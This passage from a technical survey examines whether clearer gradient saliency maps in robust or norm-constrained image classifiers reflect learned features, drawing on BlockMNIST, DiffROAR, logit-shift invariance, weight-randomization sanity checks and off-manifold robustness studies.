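Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test norm-constrained networks, and their theory does not readily explain why such networks have clearer maps. They attribute speckled gradients to sharp transitions in the network's function, and argue that whether these transitions exist matters more than how many there are. GroupSort has kinks just as ReLU does, so by this theory alone it should have no advantage over ReLU.

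## When a clear map shows what the network has learned

A map can look clear for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. A smoother function has a less speckled gradient whichever features it uses, and a map that copies the edges in a photograph looks sensible for any network. To rule out these explanations, a test needs either images for which the right map is known or a change to the network that should change the map. Most such tests have used networks trained adversarially or with a gradient penalty, so some of the answers for hard norm constraints have to come from calculation.

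### Images with an uninformative half

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch with diagonal lines, whatever the class. The patch also has edges, so a map that merely traced the input would show both blocks.

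Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard fully connected network highlighted both blocks. After 2-norm adversarial training, with $\epsilon = 2$ for the ResNet and $\epsilon = 4$ for the fully connected network, the gradients highlighted only the digit. In this case, the clear maps showed the part of the input that determined the label, rather than the outline of the whole input.

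Shah and colleagues call the fault in the standard maps *feature leakage*. The digit can appear in either block, so the network has to look in both, and its gradient also highlights the place where the digit would be in other images. To check this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the patch.

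A leaky map still shows exactly how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, including changes to the null block. But it is a mistake to infer from this that the null block's pixels mattered for the prediction.

A smaller version of the task shows how adversarial training can remove the leak. Each input has ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is the same at all five positions. Shah and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, some maximum-margin classifier has such a gradient. The standard networks they trained also gave the five positions equal weight, while networks trained against infinity-norm attacks of size 0.35 clearly highlighted the one position that carried the label.

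Equal weights fail because an attack that lowers all five numbers by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the prediction. A network can resist the attack by ignoring the part of each number between −0.35 and 0.35. After the attack, only the number that carries the label falls outside this range, so the others contribute nothing and the gradient has a single nonzero entry.

A hard constraint does not have this effect by itself. Equal weights of $K/5$ satisfy an infinity-norm cap of $K$ and give scores of $0.2K$ and $-0.2K$, which is enough for perfect accuracy. Only a loss that demands a larger score rules them out. The closest inputs of opposite classes are 1 apart in the infinity-norm, so the best score that every input can reach is $0.5K$. One function that reaches it is

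$$f(x) = \tfrac{K}{2}\,\bigl(\max_i x_i + \min_i x_i\bigr),$$

taken over the first five numbers, which a MaxMin network can compute exactly. If the other numbers contain a little noise, half of this function's gradient falls on the number that carries the label. The rest falls on the lowest of the other four when that number is 1, and on the highest of them when it is −1. The leak is smaller than with equal weights, but it has not gone. Shah and colleagues did not train norm-constrained networks, so how much these leak in practice is an open question that BlockMNIST could answer directly.

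### A test on ordinary images

For photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore introduced DiffROAR, the retraining measure that Gong and colleagues later applied to sparse maps. Shah's version trains new networks on only the top or only the bottom $k$ percent of each image's pixels, ranked by gradient size. A random ranking scores zero on average.

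| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | positive | higher than standard, by roughly 10 to 30 points at $k = 10\%$ |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | about the same as a random ranking for most $k$ | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes), ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |

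The negative scores mean that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Adversarial training under either norm improved the ranking, and a larger $\epsilon$ improved it further.

These results are weaker evidence than those from BlockMNIST, because DiffROAR does not show which pixels the original network used. A program that ignored the network and ranked pixels by the strength of nearby edges might also score above zero. Shah and colleagues call the lack of ground truth a key shortcoming of this kind of test and built BlockMNIST partly for that reason.

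### Changing the map without changing a prediction

A map of a single logit has a further weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g$ to every logit:

$$\tilde y_i(x) = y_i(x) + g(x).$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$.

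In the three-pixel classifier with logits $2x_1 - 2x_2$ for class A and $-x_1 + 2x_2$ for class B, adding $g = 5x_3$ to both logits changes the map for A from $(2,-2,0)$ to $(2,-2,5)$. The third pixel is now the brightest, even though it has no influence on the prediction. The gradient of A's logit minus B's is still $(3,-4,0)$.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After this kind of alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits were strongly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, so the weakness extends beyond plain gradients.

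An unconstrained network places no limit on $g$. In a norm-constrained network, the original and the altered logits must both respect the cap $K$, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\nabla g\|_q = \|\nabla \tilde y_i - \nabla y_i\|_q \le \|\nabla \tilde y_i\|_q + \|\nabla y_i\|_q \le 2K .$$

The constraint therefore limits the change but still allows a completely different map. For example, with two pixels, the logits $y_A = -x_1$ and $y_B = -x_2$ satisfy a cap of 1 under either norm. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ to both gives $\tilde y_A = x_2$ and $\tilde y_B = x_1$, which satisfy the same cap. The map for class A changes from a negative dot on the first pixel to a positive dot on the second, although A's lead over B remains $x_2 - x_1$.

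Under the 2-norm, the limit on $\nabla g$ is tighter than $2K$ if the cap covers the whole vector of $C$ logits, as it does in a network made of orthonormal layers. The altered and original vectors differ by $(g, \dots, g)$, whose Euclidean length is $\sqrt C\,|g|$. This difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2K$, so $\nabla g$ has a length of at most $2K/\sqrt C$. Under the infinity-norm, $(g,\dots,g)$ has size $|g|$, so the limit stays at $2K$.

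| Number of classes | Largest added gradient, 2-norm constraint | Largest added gradient, infinity-norm constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.41K$ | $2K$ |
| 10 | $0.63K$ | $2K$ |
| 1,000 | $0.063K$ | $2K$ |

If a 2-norm-constrained network has 1,000 classes and its logit gradients are close to the maximum length, its single-logit maps can hardly change in this way. They can change a lot with ten classes, and under an infinity-norm constraint the number of classes does not limit the change.

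Plotting the difference between two logits avoids the problem under any constraint, because $g$ cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so this objection doesn't apply to the MNIST maps of Anil and colleagues. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, where noise can dominate it. A two-class hKR network has only one score, whose sign gives the class, so adding a function to it would change the predictions. With more classes, the hKR loss compares each score with zero. Adding the same function to all the scores would in general change the loss, which gives some reason to expect training to settle on one version.

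With many classes, we must choose which two logits to compare. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) compare the predicted class with the rival that has the smallest estimated distance. They estimate the distance to each rival by dividing the predicted class's lead in logits by the length of that lead's gradient. Suppose a network classifies an image as the digit 3. Its lead over class 8 is 4, with a gradient of length 10, and its lead over class 5 is 3, with a gradient of length 5. The estimated distance is 0.4 to class 8 and 0.6 to class 5, so the map should compare 3 with 8, although 5 has the higher logit.

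### What the logits may contain instead

Since training constrains individual logit gradients so little, it is odd that they have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also act as a model of the images. Exponentiating a class's logit and rescaling the result gives a probability density over images, and the logit gradient points towards images where this density is higher. They hypothesize that the gradient looks sensible when this density resembles the true distribution of images in the class.

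They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. Score-matching trains the network so that its implicit density moves closer to the data distribution, and the opposite method pushes it away. A third method penalises the length of the gradient. To see what each density contained, they generated images by following the logit gradient from random inputs, then had a separate classifier label them.

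| Training | Accuracy on test images | Created images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Opposite of score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Ranking the networks by the clarity of their gradient maps gave broadly the same order. Networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty had the clearest-looking maps, and those trained with the opposite of score-matching had the noisiest. Penalising the gradient improved the implicit density even though the penalty contains no density term, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why.

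Their most awkward result for saliency maps comes from a deletion test, in which they replaced the pixels that a map ranked as least relevant with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified pixels irrelevant to the standard network better than the standard network's own gradient did. A map from one network can thus score well as an explanation of another, probably because the clearer maps show which parts of the image are relevant to the class, and any accurate classifier would tend to use those parts. If so, a good deletion score partly reflects the data as well as the network being explained.

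Srinivas and Fleuret recommend running such tests on probabilities or accuracy, since a change in a single logit includes the change in $g$. They also advise against using logit gradients as explanations. If there is no alternative, they would use them only on networks trained with score-matching or a gradient penalty. None of their networks had a hard constraint.

### Likeness to the input

Etmann and colleagues explain the clearer maps of robust networks by their growing resemblance to the input. For a two-class score $\Psi$, they define the *alignment* of an image and its gradient as

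$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla \Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|_2}.$$

For a linear score without a constant term, $x\cdot\nabla\Psi$ is the score itself, so the alignment equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. In the three-pixel example, both are 0.4, the lead of 2 divided by the gradient's length of 5. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image.

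The identity extends to deep ReLU networks without bias terms, if the distance is the linear estimate used to choose the closest rival and the score is the lead over that rival. It also holds for MaxMin networks without biases, because sorting commutes with multiplication by a positive number. If such a network is 2-norm-constrained, the gradient of the lead has length at most $\sqrt2 K$, so the alignment is at least the certified radius, which is the lead divided by $\sqrt2 K$. A large certified radius therefore guarantees that the gradient somewhat resembles the image, whatever features the network has learned.

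Biases weaken the relation between robustness and alignment, so Etmann and colleagues also tested it experimentally. They trained 16 MNIST networks and fine-tuned several copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with different penalties on the squared length of the loss gradient. These penalties act as a soft constraint near the training data. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it levelled off after an initial rise.

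Alignment between an input gradient and the image is weak evidence about learned features. For example, the gradient of $\|x\|_2$, the image's Euclidean length, is the image rescaled to length 1, so it aligns perfectly with the image but contains nothing about the class. Adding $c\|x\|_2$ to every logit adds a scaled copy of the image to every single-logit map without changing any prediction. If the network's maximum slope in the 2-norm is below the cap, a small enough $c$ keeps the modified network within it.

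The measure also misses some of the most informative parts of a map, such as the blank pixels where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Those pixels are zero, so their gradient entries add nothing to the numerator but increase the denominator. If half of the gradient's squared length lies on blank pixels, the alignment is 29% lower than if those entries were zero. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem with MNIST and warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

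They also note that alignment depends on how the images are stored. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the image $(1, 0.25, 1)$ becomes $(1, -0.5, 1)$. A constant term in the classifier can offset this change and keep the map the same, but the cosine of the angle between image and gradient rises from 0.28 to 0.67.

### Replacing the learned weights

If a map reflects learned features, it should change when those features are destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

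Plain gradients passed the test, in the sense that their maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided Backprop, which produces sharper maps by discarding negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same however many layers were random, so their sharp outlines could not have come from the learned weights. With some methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of an ImageNet network had been given random weights, so a recognisable object in a map is a poor sign of learning.

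Passing a weight-randomization check is only weak evidence, however, that a map shows what the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change greatly because of the added noise, even if the original showed little about learned features. This confound would be severe for a norm-constrained network, because ordinary random weights would break the constraint as well as erase what the network had learned.

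A fair version of the parameter-randomization test would replace each matrix with a random one that satisfies the same constraint. For a 2-norm-constrained network, that means random orthonormal matrices with $K$ unchanged. If the maps remained clear, their clarity would come from the constraint or the architecture. A brief search found no published use of the test on norm-constrained networks, though one may exist.

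For a fully connected network, symmetry predicts much of what the gradient looks like before training. Rotations of pixel space that leave the image $x$ in place don't change the distribution of a random orthonormal first layer, so the random network's gradient can have only one systematic component, a multiple of $x$. The rest points in a uniformly random direction perpendicular to $x$ and looks like noise. If the last hidden layer has 1,024 units and the output weights are also random, the slope along $x$ is typically no more than about $K/32$. A random vector of length $K$ in the space of 784-pixel images would have a component of roughly the same size along $x$.

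So the strokes in Anil and colleagues' MNIST maps from fully connected networks cannot come from the 2-norm constraint alone and must come from training. But the strokes may not be features that separate the digits, because the network might also learn where ink tends to be. Training on shuffled labels would help to distinguish these possibilities. The symmetry argument also fails for convolutional networks, because their small filters treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones even before training.

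### When a robust network's gradient should look sensible

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the most developed account of why robustness and clear gradients occur together. Realistic images fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel combinations. Some small changes to an image, such as slightly thickening a pen stroke, stay on the surface, but most random changes leave it. A network is *off-manifold robust* if changes that leave the surface affect its output less than changes along it.

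To see what this means for the map, split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Under small random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, of which $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2$ comes from the perpendicular noise. The share is

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|_2^2}{\|\nabla f\|_2^2},$$

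which also measures how far the gradient points away from realistic changes. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent as the noise shrinks to zero.

They then divide each image into a *signal*, which depends on the class, and a *distractor*, which does not, and prove that the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities, lie on the surface formed by the signals. On BlockMNIST, this classifier's map would leave the null block blank. The standard networks marked it despite nearly perfect accuracy, so high accuracy does not make a network's gradient resemble the optimal one.

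The definition of the signal depends on the data, not on what a person finds relevant. In the horse photographs with a source tag, the tag predicts the class, so it belongs to the signal. In a large collection such as ImageNet, even the background may correlate with the class. Srinivas and colleagues accept that the optimal classifier's gradient might then highlight the whole image.

Their explanation of why robust training produces these gradients is informal. A penalty on the gradient's length applies equally in all directions, but the training loss depends only on images on the surface. Reducing the slope along the surface makes the classes harder to separate, while reducing the perpendicular slope does not raise the training loss. The perpendicular part should therefore shrink first.

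#### Too little and too much robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise and 2-norm adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the directions along the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They scored the maps by how similar the classifier's gradient looked to the direction that would make the image more probable under a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

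With weak robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked noisy. Stronger training reduced the off-surface sensitivity while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant, and the maps became clearer. Beyond a certain strength, the networks also became less sensitive to realistic changes along the surface. Accuracy then fell steeply and the maps became less clear. Map clarity rose and fell in the same way for all three methods on CIFAR-10, and for adversarial training on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

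A separate experiment added the letter A to MNIST images as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. This experiment tests what the network uses more directly than scoring a map's similarity to the diffusion model's output. That score mainly shows that the map resembles realistic changes to images (perceptual alignment), and it relies on another network to judge similarity.

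None of these networks had a hard constraint, but the same reasoning suggests how one should affect the maps. Under a 2-norm cap, the squared lengths of the gradient's two parts, along the data surface and perpendicular to it, add up to at most $K^2$. A perpendicular part of length $0.6K$ leaves at most $0.8K$ for realistic changes, so training should favor removing it when the network needs all the slope it can get. If $K$ is so large that the network can separate the classes with slope to spare, training no longer favors this, and the maps may be as noisy as those of an unconstrained network. Norm preservation could even make them noisier, because when a GroupSort network's gradient stays near length $K$, a shorter part along the surface means a longer perpendicular part.

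With a very small $K$, the maps should show broad average differences between classes and less detail specific to the image. This is because cross-entropy becomes almost linear in the logits as they shrink, so training maximises the average lead of the correct class. This resembles the pure transport problem, where improving the average can worsen the result for individual images. The small cap does not exclude any pattern by itself, since dividing all the logits by ten changes neither the predictions nor the pattern of the map.

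The argument is weaker for an infinity-norm cap. Suppose realistic changes always move two pixels in the proportion 0.8 to 0.6. The gradients $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.25, 0)$ give the same slope along this direction, but 36% of the second one's squared length lies off the surface of realistic images. The first has the smaller 2-norm (1 against 1.25), but the second has the smaller 1-norm (1.25 against 1.4), so the infinity-norm cap favours the gradient that points partly away from realistic images. The same effect makes maps sparse. These maps can still be useful, since infinity-norm adversarial training also raised the DiffROAR scores of Shah and colleagues.

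#### Recent uses of the account

Researchers have since used the link between robustness and clear gradients more than they have tested it. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use the internal features of robust networks to measure how similar two images look. With this measure, they gradually turn an image into one of another class while keeping each step realistic. They use this method to explain ordinary networks, and they don't claim that those networks have learned the robust networks' features.

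Earlier studies complicate the theory because they found adversarial examples that lie on the surface formed by realistic images. Such an image looks realistic and still shows the original object, but it fools the network. A gradient that points along the surface may therefore show nothing that a person would regard as a change of class.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that attackers can reconstruct more recognisable training faces from more robust networks. They suggest that gradients concentrated on realistic changes could explain both the robustness and the clearer reconstructions, but they did not measure the direction of the gradients. They cite a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues in which reconstruction worked better when the network's loss gradients aligned with the images that the attacker's generator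 could produce.

### Training a network to have clear maps

If clear gradients and robustness share a cause, training for one might produce the other. Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, took target maps from a network that had undergone 2-norm adversarial training, smoothed them with SmoothGrad and removed the small values. They then trained new networks on ordinary images with the loss

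$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda_d \cos\bigl(\nabla y_c,\, I\bigr) + \lambda_m \|\nabla y_c\|_2,$$

where $y_c$ is the logit of the correct class and $I$ is the target map. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the third keeps it short.

To separate the two effects, they repeated the training with the pixels of each target map randomly shuffled, and with targets from a standard network. A further comparison penalised the gradients of all the logits without any target. The table gives accuracy under attack:

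| Training | MNIST, 2-norm 1.5 | MNIST, infinity-norm 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 2-norm 80/255 | CIFAR-10, infinity-norm 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 9.3% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Gradient penalty, no target | 82.6% | 60.6% | 59.0% | 32.3% |
| Targets from a standard network | 81.2% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 28.0% |
| Shuffled targets from the robust network | 78.8% | 54.4% | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| Targets from the robust network | 85.3% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 46.6% |
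| Adversarial training (source of the targets) | 89.9% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

In three of the four columns, shuffled targets produced most of the gain even though they contain no recognisable shapes, so shorter gradients probably account for much of it. Intact maps added another 5 to 17 points. Shuffling more of the pixels made the MNIST networks less accurate under attack even though their gradients also became shorter, so length alone cannot explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary accuracy of networks trained with target maps was 9 to 11 points lower than with standard training.

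Maps from a robust network contain information about which features are robust, so a new network trained to match them may inherit its teacher's robustness rather than gain it from the maps' clarity. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the target maps usually helped, and that on MNIST the new network withstood infinity-norm attacks of size 0.25 better than its teacher did, with 41% accuracy against 32%. But they tuned the settings on unsmoothed maps from the robust network and reused them for the other targets, which may have favoured maps from the robust network. An earlier version of the study, *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019), used a different loss and a smaller network, and found almost no advantage over the plain gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 (51.4% against 51.3%).

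Srinivas and Fleuret's result also rules out any general law that clear logit maps make a network robust. Noack and colleagues' loss acts on the gradient of a single logit, so a flexible enough network could match every target by adding the same function to all its logits, which would leave its predictions exactly as fragile as before. The measured gains in robustness suggest that training did more than this, but the maps could have looked just as good without those gains.
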